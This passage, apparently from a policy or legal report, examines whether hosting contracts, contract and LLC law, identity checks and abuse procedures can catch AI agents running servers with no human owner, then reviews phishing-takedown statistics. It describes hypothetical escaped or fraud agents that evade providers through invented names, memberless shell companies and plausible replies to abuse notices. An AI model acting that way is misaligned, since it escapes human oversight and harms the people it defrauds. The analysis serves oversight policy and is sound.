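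The same contract lets Google review a customer's applications and data while investigating a possible violation of the acceptable-use policy. This right is broader than the one AWS claims in its customer agreement, but Google would need to suspect a violation to use it, and the quiet agent gives it no reason for suspicion.

### Clauses about AI agents

Google Cloud (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its terms, which shows that it added terms for "Agentic AI Services" in April 2025 and a definition of them in January 2026. The current acceptable-use policy, which dates from June 2026 or later, explicitly covers customers who use those services or AI agents, so a customer whose agent sends spam can't argue that the ban on spam covers only people. But the policy's sentence on agents is written as if every agent has a customer using it, and it doesn't require anyone to supervise one.

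One rule in the policy does tie accounts to people. Customers of Google Workspace, the company's office software, may not create user accounts assigned to business functions "rather than to human beings" in order to share files. The rule is narrow, and Google probably wrote it to protect its per-user fee. A similar rule for servers would be easy to write, but it would also affect the many honest companies that run servers from accounts belonging to a department or a program.

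Other hosts' new AI clauses mostly don't address agents without owners. The AI provisions that Bluehost added to its *Terms of Service* (2026) in July and August, for example, cover the AI products it sells and the credits customers need to use them.

A much smaller host, run by stux (2026), tried banning AI agents outright. In September 2026 stux wrote on the social network Mastodon that agents were ignoring the ban. To recover some of the "massive costs they brought us", stux replaced it with fees of €100 for processing an agent's account and €10 per email, doubled if the agent ignores this rule too. The post was partly a joke and describes one operator's experience, but it shows that a host noticed agents and didn't want them. An agent that ignored the ban has no obvious reason to pay the fees, and stux would need to find a person to bill.

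A ban on agents opening accounts is also a poor way to exclude ownerless agents. It blocks an agent that a responsible company has sent to open an account, but not an agent running on an account that a person opened and later abandoned.

### Conditions for holding an account

The conditions in the customer agreement look more promising, because they concern the customer rather than the customer's behaviour. The June 2026 version of the AWS agreement (AWS, 2026) begins by having customers state that they are "lawfully able to enter into contracts", and gives a child as an example of someone who isn't. Anybody who accepts the terms for a company also states that they have legal authority to bind it. Under contract law, software acting for itself can't truthfully make either statement.

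The remaining conditions are easier to meet. An AWS account needs a valid email address and a valid form of payment. The customer must keep the address current, but nobody has to read what arrives there. An email from AWS counts as received when AWS sends it, "whether or not you actually receive the email". Google's contract works the same way. These clauses let the provider proceed against a customer who never answers, but they also mean that not answering doesn't by itself break a rule.

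Since February 2023, Google Cloud has required customers who mainly host other people's content, or run a marketplace for other people's goods, to keep a monitored channel through which Google can reach them. The quiet agent sells its own work, so this requirement doesn't apply to it.

AWS's customer agreement does not generally require customers' details to be accurate, but it incorporates separate service terms that probably do. The service terms of Sinnet, the company that operates AWS's Beijing region, require customers to provide information that is "accurate, complete, and not misleading". Diffchecker's *AWS Terms and Conditions*, an anonymous copy of AWS's worldwide service terms from early 2022, applies the same words to registration details. AWS has probably kept the clause, since it has little reason to drop it. Google's 2025 contract is vaguer and makes the customer "responsible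 for" the information used to create the account.

AWS also forbids customers to transfer their login credentials to any other "entity or person", though they may share private keys with agents and subcontractors working on their behalf. A program is neither an entity nor a person in the usual legal sense, so giving one the password doesn't clearly break the rule. Another clause makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, whether or not the customer authorised it. An inattentive owner is therefore responsible for an agent's mistakes, but if the agent has no owner, the clause leaves AWS with nobody to hold responsible.

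### Ending an account without a reason

AWS and Google can both drop a customer who has broken no rules. AWS can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, and Google's 2025 contract gives it the same right for its cloud platform. Either company could therefore give notice by email and close the account a month later if it learned that a well-behaved agent had no owner.

A breach mainly speeds up the process. AWS can end the agreement immediately if it has grounds to suspend the account and the problem can't be fixed. Google gained a similar power on 2 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Customers in serious breach used to have 30 days after written notice to fix the problem, but Google can now skip that period if it reasonably decides that the breach can't be fixed. An account under an invented name might qualify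 if the agent has no owner, because there would be no real name to replace it with.

Both contracts have also had clauses about customers that go out of business. AWS may suspend a customer that has stopped operating in the ordinary course or is going through bankruptcy or dissolution, which would cover a failed start-up that forgot to close its account. Google's 2025 contract let either side terminate if the other ceased business. The wording that ConductAtlas quotes from before the September change allows immediate termination only for an uncured breach, and Google's log shows that the insolvency ground was removed in October 2025. So the rule that best fits an abandoned agent has become weaker at Google, probably for reasons unrelated to AI.

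Google can also end a neglected project with 30 days' notice if, for 60 days, the project has run up no fees and either nobody has opened the management console or there has been no network traffic. Google wrote the clause to clear out projects that cost it money and earn nothing, and it doesn't apply to a working agent that pays its bill.

### Whether software can make a contract

Computers have made contracts for decades. A shop's stock system can order more paper from a supplier's sales system with no person involved, so the law had to decide whether such an order binds anyone.

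In the United States, the main relevant law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that almost every state has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human on either side knew about it, but the parties are the people or organizations using the programs. The act defines a transaction as something between persons, and its list of persons includes companies, governments and estates, but not software. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also treats a person as the party, providing that a program's involvement doesn't invalidate a contract if its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

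In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that US judges often follow, treats a computer program as a tool that can be neither an agent nor a principal, and attributes its acts to whoever uses it. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and it can't be a customer in its own right either.

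Singapore's highest court kept to the tool view even for some unusual trades in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), upholding cryptocurrency sales that software had made at roughly 250 times the market price. To decide whether anybody had taken unfair advantage of a mistake, the judges asked what the programmer had known when writing the program. That test made sense for a trading program that always does the same thing with the same inputs, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer could not have listed in advance the contracts it might enter. The 1999 US act's drafters noted that programs might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

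In 2024 the United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that has legal force only where a country enacts it. If the parties have agreed how to attribute an automated system's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A party may also be unable to rely on an action if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected it and the party knew or should have known that it was unexpected. This rule helps a company whose purchasing agent mistakenly orders ten thousand chairs, but it doesn't help AWS work out whom it is dealing with when no company sent the agent.

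Applying any of these rules requires first identifying a user. If an agent has escaped from its developer and rented a server, the most obvious candidate is the developer, but the developer wasn't using it to rent servers and would probably deny any connection with the account. A court might still hold the developer responsible, for example for carelessness, but that wouldn't make it AWS's customer. The law is unsettled even for incidents with a known developer. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins are possible, but that some legal experts think prosecutors would face an extremely high burden.

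If a court can't find anyone bound by the agreement, there is probably no contract. The agent would then be worse off than a customer who had broken the rules, because it would have no right to 30 days' notice or any other protection in the agreement. The provider could switch off the server as soon as it understood the situation. In practice, the provider wouldn't see that there was no contract, since the server starts when someone clicks "I Accept" and a card payment goes through.

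### A company run by software

In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that existing US law already lets software with no person behind it act through a company. Bayern proposes using a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business whose owners are called members. US states let members write almost anything into the operating agreement, which sets the company's internal rules.

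Bayern argues that software can run an LLC without being recognised as a legal person itself. Someone founds the LLC as its only member, with an operating agreement that commits the company to doing whatever a particular piece of software decides. The founder transfers money or property to the company and then resigns, leaving it with no members. The company remains a legal person that can own things, sue and sign contracts, while the software makes its decisions.

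The uniform act on LLCs, which many states have followed, provides that a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that an operating agreement can override. If a court disagreed, two companies could each be the other's only member, which would meet the requirement with no human members.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted that such companies were possible and was alarmed by them, because software can't go to prison and there are no human owners to shame or fine. LoPucki also doubted that states would close the gap, because they compete for registration fees. Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that the statutes don't support Bayern's reading and that courts would be unlikely to adopt it. Legislators made LLCs flexible so that people could organise their businesses as they liked,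 and it would be odd to read that flexibility as allowing LLCs with no people.

Scherer's objection seems the stronger one if a case ever reaches a judge, but that may take a long time. Somebody has to challenge the company first, and a company that pays its bills and its annual fee gives nobody a reason to. A hosting provider is unlikely to do it, because it can see that the company is registered, and many states' registers don't list members, so they wouldn't show that the company has none.

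A memberless company also needs things that people usually arrange, such as a bank account and a registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. A provider could write to the registered agent, but these firms forward mail for thousands of companies and don't run any of them, so a letter about the quiet AI agent would be forwarded to the AI agent itself.

### Four versions of the quiet agent

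Whether provider rules forbid the agent depends on how it came to have no owner. In each of the four cases below, the agent does the same lawful work.

The simplest case is an owner who has died. The owner was able to make contracts at sign-up, gave a real name and used a working card, so every statement to AWS was true. In common-law countries, a contract normally passes to the dead person's estate unless it depended on that person's own skill, so the executor may now legally own the agent without knowing it exists. But the AWS agreement requires consent to transfer an account and binds only "permitted" successors, so the executor may have to ask AWS before taking over. AWS could perhaps suspend the account because the customer has ceased to operate, although that clause seems written for businesses. More likely, the bank will learn of the death and cancel the card.

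An operator who loses interest and leaves a prepaid balance has broken even fewer rules. The operator is alive, the contract continues, and AWS's terms make the operator responsible for anything the agent does. AWS's and Google's contracts require customers to secure their accounts and prevent unauthorised use, but they don't require anyone to check that a program is still wanted. A balance of $300 would keep a $5-a-month server running for five years, if the agent's other costs were covered. Google's rule on neglected projects wouldn't apply, because the project would still incur fees each month, even if the balance covered them.

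Giving an invented name breaches the accuracy clause wherever one applies, and AWS can suspend an account immediately if its use "could be fraudulent". A person who signs with a false name is generally still bound by the contract, because who made the agreement matters more in law than the name they used. If the agent invented the name itself, there may be nobody to bind. The provider could not tell these two accounts apart until it checked the customer's identity. Google can bill dishonest customers more often or make them buy credits first, but that would make little difference to an agent that has the money.

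A shell company is the best disguise because it really exists, its name is accurate, and it can make contracts. Whoever accepts the provider's terms must have authority to bind the company, which a human director would have. If the software accepted them, the company could argue that it was using the software as a tool, as the 1999 act allows. That argument would fail if a court rejected Bayern's theory, but no provider examines a customer's operating agreement before renting out a $5 server. If the company stopped paying its annual fee, the state could eventually dissolve it, and AWS would then have grounds to suspend the account if it found out.

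| How the agent lost its owner | Who the contract binds | Account condition broken | What might end it without a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner died | The owner's estate | Probably none | The bank cancels the card, or an executor finds the account |
| Operator left a prepaid balance | The operator | None | The balance runs out |
| Account in an invented name | Whoever opened it, or possibly nobody | Accurate details, and perhaps the ability to make contracts | An identity check |
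| Shell company | The company, if it validly exists | Probably none | The company is dissolved and the provider hears of it |

### Whether an unchecked rule is a ban

One argument that the rules already forbid a well-behaved agent with no owner relies on the AWS customer agreement as a whole. The agreement is written for a customer who can make contracts, receive notices, cooperate with AWS and fix a breach within 30 days. An account with nobody behind it can do none of these things, so on this reading the agreement excludes it, even if no single clause forbids it.

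This argument doesn't show that the rules forbid a well-behaved agent with no owner, though it is a reasonable account of what the drafters had in mind. Most of those duties begin only when something goes wrong, and nothing has gone wrong with the quiet agent. Courts also tend to read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. A provider that wanted to forbid abandoned accounts could have required a responsible person at all times in its terms, as Google did for customers who host other people's content. Of the four versions, only the one with the invented name clearly breaks a condition.

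The opposite view is that a condition doesn't forbid anything if nobody checks it. In one small example, agents ignored stux's ban until the operator gave up on it. The larger providers take the customer's word on legal capacity, just as websites take a visitor's word about being over 18. Interviews by Stivala and colleagues also suggest that few hosting firms would look for this kind of breach.

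But a condition that a provider doesn't check still has some legal effect. Both the AWS agreement and Google's 2025 contract state that failing to enforce a term doesn't waive it. If AWS hosted the quiet agent under a false name for six years and then found out, it could still act on the breach. Unchecked conditions therefore help a provider that has found a breach to remove the customer quickly and defend the decision later.

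Both contracts bar outsiders from enforcing their terms, apart from narrow exceptions. A worried neighbour, a rival translator or a developer who recognised its own escaped model could report the false name to AWS, but couldn't compel AWS to enforce the rule. A provider that earns a few dollars a month from a trouble-free account has little reason to spend an hour of an employee's time on it.

On balance, the second view is closer to the truth. AWS and Google can remove the quiet agent under their contracts, even without a reason, but in most versions nothing in the contracts would alert the host to a problem. An employee who received a credible report that a customer had died would find no violation to record, and would have to ask a manager to end the contract without cause.

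## Contacting the customer, checking identity and suspending the account

Once an abuse desk accepts a complaint, it usually sends the customer a notice, passing on the complaint and asking for a fix or an explanation, often by a deadline. If the customer provides neither, the provider can block a port or a single server, then suspend the account, and finally end the contract and delete the data. The customer can reply at most of these stages.

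AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports*, a guide for customers who have received an abuse notice, attributes the reported abuse to servers that run vulnerable software, are misconfigured or have been broken into. An ownerless agent's server may have none of these problems.

### Deadlines and what follows them

The deadlines that large providers publish are short.

| Provider | Deadline | What the customer must do | What can follow |
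|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 24 hours, though a notice may set its own deadline | Reply and explain how it will prevent a recurrence | AWS may block servers or suspend the account |
| Google Cloud (2025 contract) | 24 hours | Correct the violation | Google may suspend the service until the customer corrects it |
| Cloudflare | 24 hours | Respond with any relevant information | Possible interruption of service |
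| The Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied | 6 hours | Remove a botnet controller listed by Spamhaus | Automatic suspension |

Only the Dutch host's deadline led automatically to suspension. AWS tells customers that it "might" act after 24 hours, and they can ask for an extension and give a reason.

Smaller hosts have fewer fixed rules. Stivala and colleagues interviewed one firm that first considered whether a reported flaw endangered its own machines, other customers or sensitive data. If it didn't, and the customer wasn't paying for premium service, the firm only sent an email. Several other firms sometimes disabled hacked sites without waiting for a reply, because customers were so slow to respond.

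A suspension stops the server but normally leaves the data in place. The AWS agreement has long given customers 30 days after the contract ends to retrieve their data, unless AWS ended the contract for a breach. Microsoft waits 30 to 90 days before deleting the data of a cancelled Azure subscription. An ownerless agent's disk may hold the best evidence of where the agent came from, such as its first instructions, the names of its files and a record of who last logged in. Once the provider deletes the disk, nobody is likely to find out whether a developer lost control of the agent or a customer forgot it.

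### Acting before writing to the customer

Providers skip the notice, or send it afterwards, when waiting would let the harm continue. Google's 2025 contract allows immediate suspension if a customer's use could harm Google's services or other customers, if Google suspects an intruder is using the account, or if the law requires it. If an account poses a security risk to anyone, AWS can suspend it immediately after giving notice.

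Most of the firms in Stivala and colleagues' interviews would treat phishing pages this way. Two that also sold domain names said they would immediately suspend a domain used for something illegal and tell both the customer and the company hosting the site. The fraud agent would therefore lose a copied bank page before it could object. A provider with good scan detection would probably also restrict the scanning agent before it could respond.

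Without such detection, the scanning agent gets a notice, and so does a fraud agent whose shop never ships anything. The quiet agent would almost certainly get one too if anyone reported it. It then matters who, or what, reads the customer's mail.

### When the agent reads the notice

The provider sends the notice to the address on the account. If the agent controls that mailbox and replies, the provider learns only that something at that address can write a sensible email. The provider can then watch whether the complaints stop.

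A competent agent can pass both tests without human involvement. The scanning agent could reply that it had found a faulty script and switched it off, and then actually do so. That would be a success for the abuse desk, because the accounting firm would no longer be under attack. But nobody would have taken responsibility for the scanning, and the agent might start again next month for the same reason.

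Complaints can also stop while the misuse continues. Network operators often block a bad address without reporting it again. A customer of the fraud agent's shop may give up after one complaint, and the agent could reply that "the parcel is delayed and we have offered a refund", as an honest shop might.

AWS shares information with someone who reports abuse only if whoever controls the server gives permission. If an agent controls the server, AWS would need its permission to share information with the agent's victim.

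An agent can easily meet the 24-hour deadline because it can reply at any hour. A business whose only two employees are both travelling would find this much harder. A short deadline works well for catching accounts that nobody watches, but some of those accounts belong to honest people.

An agent might also tell the truth about itself, as the one on the DN42 network did. If an abuse desk asked who was legally responsible for a server, an ownerless agent might reply that it didn't know of anyone, which would give the desk good reason to look further. But AWS advises customers to explain what they have done about the abuse, and a customer can do that fully without saying who they are.

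### When nobody answers

An ownerless agent that doesn't read its mail is more likely to be suspended. If its developer set up the account with a work address and then left the company, the notice goes to a mailbox that nobody reads. AWS may block the server after a day without a reply. Cloudflare asks customers to keep an abuse contact that they monitor, preferably a mailing list that reaches several people. If a customer doesn't, Cloudflare sends complaints to the customer's hosting provider.

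The procedure works best against abandoned agents that do harm and don't answer the host's messages. But it depends on the host's staff following up, and some hosts consider their duty done once they have told the customer.

A failed payment leads to suspension more reliably. The provider's billing software retries the card, sends reminders, suspends the account and eventually closes it, and a well-written reply to the reminders doesn't settle the bill. This process takes weeks or months, and it may not start when a card expires, because card networks run services that pass a customer's new card details to companies that charge it regularly. A forgotten subscription can therefore continue through several replacement cards.

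### What identity checks prove

A provider could learn more by checking who the customer is, but most checks happen at sign-up. In 2021 the US government asked cloud companies about their practices. They replied that they collected no uniform set of data but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). AWS also sends a code to verify the customer's phone number. Some hosts ask for an identity document if a sign-up looks risky, and large customers who want to pay by invoice usually have to provide company records and deal with a salesperson.

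Providers can run the same checks after a complaint, but they often require less. A customer who thinks AWS has blocked them must write from the account's main email address or its security contact address. This stops a stranger from getting someone else's server unblocked, but it doesn't show that the writer is a person.

| Check | What it shows | Ownerless accounts it could expose |
|---|---|---|
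| Reply from the account's email address | Someone or something reads the mailbox | An abandoned account whose mail nobody reads |
| Code sent to a phone | The customer can use that number today | An abandoned account whose number no longer works |
| Card payment | A bank issued the card and accepts the charge | A dead owner's account, once the bank stops the card |
| Identity document with a live photo | A real person took part on that day | An account in an invented name; any abandoned account, if the provider repeats the check |
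| Company records | The company exists and, in some countries, who runs it | The account of a dissolved company |
| Conversation with a named employee | Someone at the company knows about the server | Most abandoned company accounts |

A payment card seems the most useful check at sign-up, because the law usually requires banks to identify cardholders. But the provider relies on the bank's check without seeing the evidence, and the cardholder may know nothing about the server. An identity document with a live photo is stronger, but it proves only that somebody took part in opening the account. A person who opened an account honestly can later abandon the agent.

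Company records are more useful in some countries than in others. A British company must have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity with the companies register. The United States had planned a federal register of the people who own or control companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register can't be used to find the memberless companies that Bayern describes.

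Each check in the table applies only to a single moment, so these checks work best against false names. To find out that an owner has died or lost interest, the provider has to repeat a check that needs a living person, and it rarely has a reason to.

### The American proposal to identify foreign customers

The US government came close to making identity checks mandatory. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would verify their foreign customers, because hackers abroad were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. An October 2023 order on AI extended the planned rules to foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the proposal in January 2024 and noted that other industries already had similar checks.

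The proposal would have required providers to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and the internet addresses used to manage the account. Providers would have had to verify the identity only of foreign customers, using methods they chose themselves that gave them a "reasonable belief" about who those customers were. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

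If a provider couldn't verify a customer, it would have followed a written plan for when to refuse an account, when to allow access under closer monitoring and when to close the account. The plan would also have had to give legitimate customers who failed the check a way to resolve the problem. Providers would have kept the records for two years after an account closed or was last used. BIS estimated that the rule would affect at least 25 companies, and up to 1,837 if every American telecoms reseller also resold cloud services.

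One part of the proposal would have come close to requiring an owner. For accounts held by companies, providers would have had to identify the beneficial owners, meaning any individual who had substantial control of the company or held at least 25% of it. BIS defined an individual as a natural person, so a memberless company would have had nobody to name, and an honest application would have failed. But the proposal required checks when an account opened and when it gained a new beneficial owner, not when its last owner disappeared. BIS also asked the public whether providers should ask again for a foreign customer's details when somebody used an account after two years of inactivity, but that wouldn't catch an agent that works every day.

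Some commenters on the 2021 plans thought competent criminals would get past any identity check, and others worried about the cost. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they were training. The group also asked for clearer guidance on an exemption that BIS had offered to companies with good anti-abuse programmes.

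The proposal doesn't seem to have become law, though there is no public sign that the government has formally withdrawn it. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the parts about resellers and AI training, though the 2021 order came from his first term. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as not finalised, based on a text collected in March 2025. In 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by a company that sells identity checks, still treated the final rule as something to prepare for.

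BIS did issue a rule about cloud customers in November 2026, but its purpose was export control. Until then, American export controls had let data centres give customers remote access to chips that they couldn't have shipped to them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

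The BIS rule on remote GPU access imposes a duty to identify customers, but only at a very large scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the government's measure of computing speed. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas Air and colleagues' largest self-copying model ran on two. The rule also concerns a company's nationality, so an agent on a $5 server in Ohio falls outside it on both counts.

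### Duties in other countries

The European Union has no general rule requiring hosts to identify the people who rent servers, but it does have identity rules for online marketplaces and domain registrars. Under the Digital Services Act, marketplaces where consumers buy from traders must obtain each trader's contact details, payment account and a copy of an identity document, and must make reasonable efforts to check them. Small marketplaces are exempt. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires member states to make domain registrars collect and verify registrants' details. The fraud agent might therefore face an identity check when it registered a domain name or joined a large marketplace, but not when it rented its server. The quiet agent could face one if it sold its translations through a marketplace.

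The United Kingdom also seems to have no general duty of this kind for server rental. Providers in the UK, the EU and the United States must avoid dealing with people under sanctions. Many therefore check customers' names against official lists, but an invented name is unlikely to appear on them.

India requires much more. Since 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required data centres, virtual-server companies and cloud providers to keep customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers for at least five years. They must also record each customer's ownership and reason for renting. This is close to the information a provider would need to judge whether an agent had an owner, though it describes the customer at registration and could be years out of date. The rule also covered virtual private network (VPN) companies, several of which removed their servers from India because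 they had promised customers not to keep such records.

### Customers cut off by mistake

A provider can remove an ownerless agent by suspending accounts quickly and investigating afterwards. This would also cut off honest customers, and a few well-known cases show that the consequences can be serious.

In 2019 the cloud company DigitalOcean locked the account of Raisup, a two-person French start-up. Raisup had briefly launched about ten servers to process data, and software that looked for cryptocurrency mining flagged this as abuse. Support staff restored the account after the founders explained, but DigitalOcean soon locked it again and told them that it had declined to reactivate it. The founders couldn't reach their databases or backups. DigitalOcean restored the account and apologised after one of them described the case on Twitter and it spread widely. Both the software and the staff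 who reviewed the appeal made mistakes, so human review doesn't always correct a mistaken suspension.

The New York Times reported another case in 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his small son's infected groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. Google closed his account, which also held his email and phone service. The police investigated and found no crime, but the investigator had trouble telling him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account. This was a personal account, not a rented server, but if a customer keeps email and servers with one company, suspending the account could also cut off their email and make it look as if the servers had no owner.

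Mistaken deletion is worse than mistaken suspension because it may be permanent. In 2024 Google deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members. A Google employee had left a setting blank a year earlier, so the system treated the contract as expired. Google sent no warning because UniSuper hadn't asked for the deletion. Members couldn't use their online accounts for more than a week. UniSuper recovered partly because it had backups with another company.

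Most of the safeguards against such mistakes are simple. Providers can restrict one server or one type of traffic before they restrict the whole account, leave backups and email working, and keep the data until an appeal is over. They can also write to a second contact and have a different employee review the appeal. In the EU, the host must give its reasons for a suspension. However, the right to an internal appeal under the Digital Services Act applies only to customers of online platforms, so somebody who rents a bare server has to rely on the contract and the courts.

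Some of these safeguards also help identify an ownerless agent. If a provider pauses a server and keeps its data, an honest customer usually notices and complains, as Raisup's founders did within hours. The provider can then ask for a check that needs a person, such as a video call or an identity document. An abandoned agent may have nobody to complete the check, and an agent that ran only on that server can't write an appeal while the server is paused. An agent with servers elsewhere could still reply by email but would have more trouble with a video call.

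Suspending accounts before checking identity causes an outage for every honest customer on the list. With the detector described earlier, a provider would interrupt about 1,000 lawful servers to find 99 ownerless agents. Some of those servers would belong to clinics or shops, and some owners would be on holiday and appear not to exist for two weeks. That harm may be reasonable when an agent is attacking other networks. It is hard to justify when an agent is not, because the provider would learn nearly as much by politely requesting identification and allowing several weeks for a reply.

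## How long phishing sites and malware servers stay online

Researchers have measured how quickly online abuse disappears, mostly for phishing pages and sites that distribute malware. They collect addresses where abuse has been detected and check each one repeatedly until it stops responding. The time until then is called the address's uptime. Nobody seems to have done this for AI agents, so these measurements are the best available guide to how long an ownerless agent might last once its provider receives a complaint.

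### Starting and stopping the clock

A site's measured uptime depends on when the measurement starts. Suppose the fraud agent puts up a copy of a bank's login page on Monday morning. A blocklist adds the page on Wednesday morning, the bank complains to the host that evening, and the host removes the page on Thursday morning. The uptime is 72 hours from when the page went up, 24 hours from the listing and 12 hours from the complaint. Outsiders seldom know when a page went up, so most studies measure from the listing.

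Studies that start timing a phishing site late underestimate how long it stayed online. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses and checked when Google Safe Browsing, the list most browsers use to warn visitors, added them. Google listed only 18.4% of them, and about 84% of those listings came after the site was already offline. A study that timed sites from Google's listing would have recorded an uptime of zero for most of its sample.

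Researchers also need repeated probes to tell when a site has gone offline. Lee and colleagues' program visited each site every 30 minutes and counted it as offline after three failures in a row. A single failure would have been a poor test, because 42% of the sites failed at least once. Even with this rule, 3.2% of the sites came back later.

A site sometimes keeps responding after the phishing page is gone because a generic advertising page has replaced it. To account for this, Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, fingerprinted each page and counted any real change as a removal. Neither checking whether a site responds nor comparing fingerprints shows who removed the page. It may have been the host, the registrar, the owner of a hacked site or the criminal.

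### Why the median and the mean part ways

Suppose a provider removes five abusive servers after 1, 2, 6, 24 and 720 hours. The median (middle) time is 6 hours, but the mean is about 151 hours. The provider could truthfully report that it typically removes abuse within 6 hours, even though abuse on its network lasts more than six days on average.

The median better describes what happens to an ordinary complaint, but the mean is a better guide to harm, because the one server that lasted a month accounts for 96% of the hours in which the five servers could have hurt anybody.

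The median and the mean can rank two botnets in opposite orders. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) compares how long hijacked household devices stayed active in Mozi and Hajime. The median was higher in Mozi, at 7.3 hours against 5.6, but the mean was higher in Hajime, at 97 hours against 41. Hajime had more very short lifetimes and more very long ones.

A survival curve plots the share of sites still online against time, which avoids having to choose one number. In the example, the curve falls to 80% after one hour, 60% after two, 40% after six and 20% after 24, and stays there until the last server disappears on day 30. The median lifetime is the time at which the curve drops below 50%, which here is six hours.

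The curve also helps with sites that are still up when a study ends. If the researchers in the example stop after a week, they know only that the fifth server lasted at least 168 hours. Leaving that server out would cut the mean to about 8 hours and the median to 4. Counting it as 168 hours would give the right median but a mean of only 40 hours.

The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each server for as long as somebody was watching it. At each removal, it multiplies the surviving share by the fraction of servers still being watched that stayed online. In the example, that gives 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 20%. The curve stops at one week, with no estimate of what happened afterward.

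A few sites that stay online can raise the average removal time considerably. In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) timed the removal of child sexual abuse images from 2,585 websites that the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, had learned of in 2007. The 2,531 sites that removed the images at least once took 562 hours on average. Including the 54 sites that had never removed them, 2% of the sample, raised the mean to 719 hours, or 30 days. Those sites were still online when the study ended, and the calculation used their age at that point, so the true mean was higher.

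### Phishing sites from 2007 to 2020

A 2007 study by Moore and Clayton took phishing addresses from PhishTank, a public site where volunteers report and check them, and tested each one twice an hour over eight weeks. The 1,695 ordinary phishing sites lasted 62 hours on average after being reported, with a median of about 20 hours. 28% lasted more than two days, and one lasted over 17 weeks. Sites reported around a weekend lasted no longer than others, even though abuse desks have fewer staff then.

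The lifetimes fitted a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. With Moore and Clayton's estimated parameters (3.01 and 1.47, for times in hours), the median is e^3.01, or about 20 hours, and the mean is e^(3.01 + 1.47²/2), or about 60 hours. The mean is about three times the median because of the spread in lifetimes, which the 1.47 measures. Moore and Clayton thought the pattern arose because removal depends on several separate conditions, such as whether someone detects the site, whether the host is used to such requests, and whether the bank has contacts in the right country. A site can stay online for months when several of these conditions are not met.

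The same study also covered a gang that spread its fake bank pages over a pool of hijacked machines and bought domain names that pointed to whichever machines still worked. The domain names lasted 95 hours on average and the machines 172 hours. A registrar controls the name, while a hosting or internet company controls the machine. The number of names that disappeared on a given day was almost uncorrelated with the number of machines that disappeared, which suggests that the two kinds of company hardly coordinated.

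Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, counted victims instead of probing pages. Many fake PayPal pages load the logo and other images from PayPal's own servers, which therefore recorded each victim's visit. According to Lee and colleagues, an average campaign lasted about 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. A page can stay online long after its last victim visits. A small group of campaigns accounted for 89% of the victims, so an average over all campaigns is a poor guide to the largest ones. Lee and colleagues also note that most phishing sites don't load images from the company they imitate and so wouldn't appear in such data.

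### Malware sites and a rising average

URLhaus, the malware project run by abuse.ch, measures takedown time from when it sends a complaint to the provider, so its figures come closer than most to the time an abuse desk takes. By the end of September 2018, abuse.ch had sent 38,924 reports, and sites went offline an average of 3 days and 2.5 hours after being reported. Of the roughly 600 hosting providers it had notified, 104 (16%) reacted within 6 hours on average and 13 within an hour. The slowest took nearly 20 days.

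In January 2019, abuse.ch (2019) reported an average removal time of 8 days and 10 hours, almost three times the figure from four months earlier. Abuse desks probably hadn't slowed down that much. The 2018 averages left out sites that were still online, some of which had been up for more than three months. If the method stayed the same, each of those sites would have entered the average only after it was removed, adding a very long removal time. The average for one large Chinese network rose from about a day and a half to more than a month between the two reports, which is consistent with the network removing some old sites. In a young project like this one, the average time for completed removals tends to be too low.

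### Twelve probes per address in the EU study

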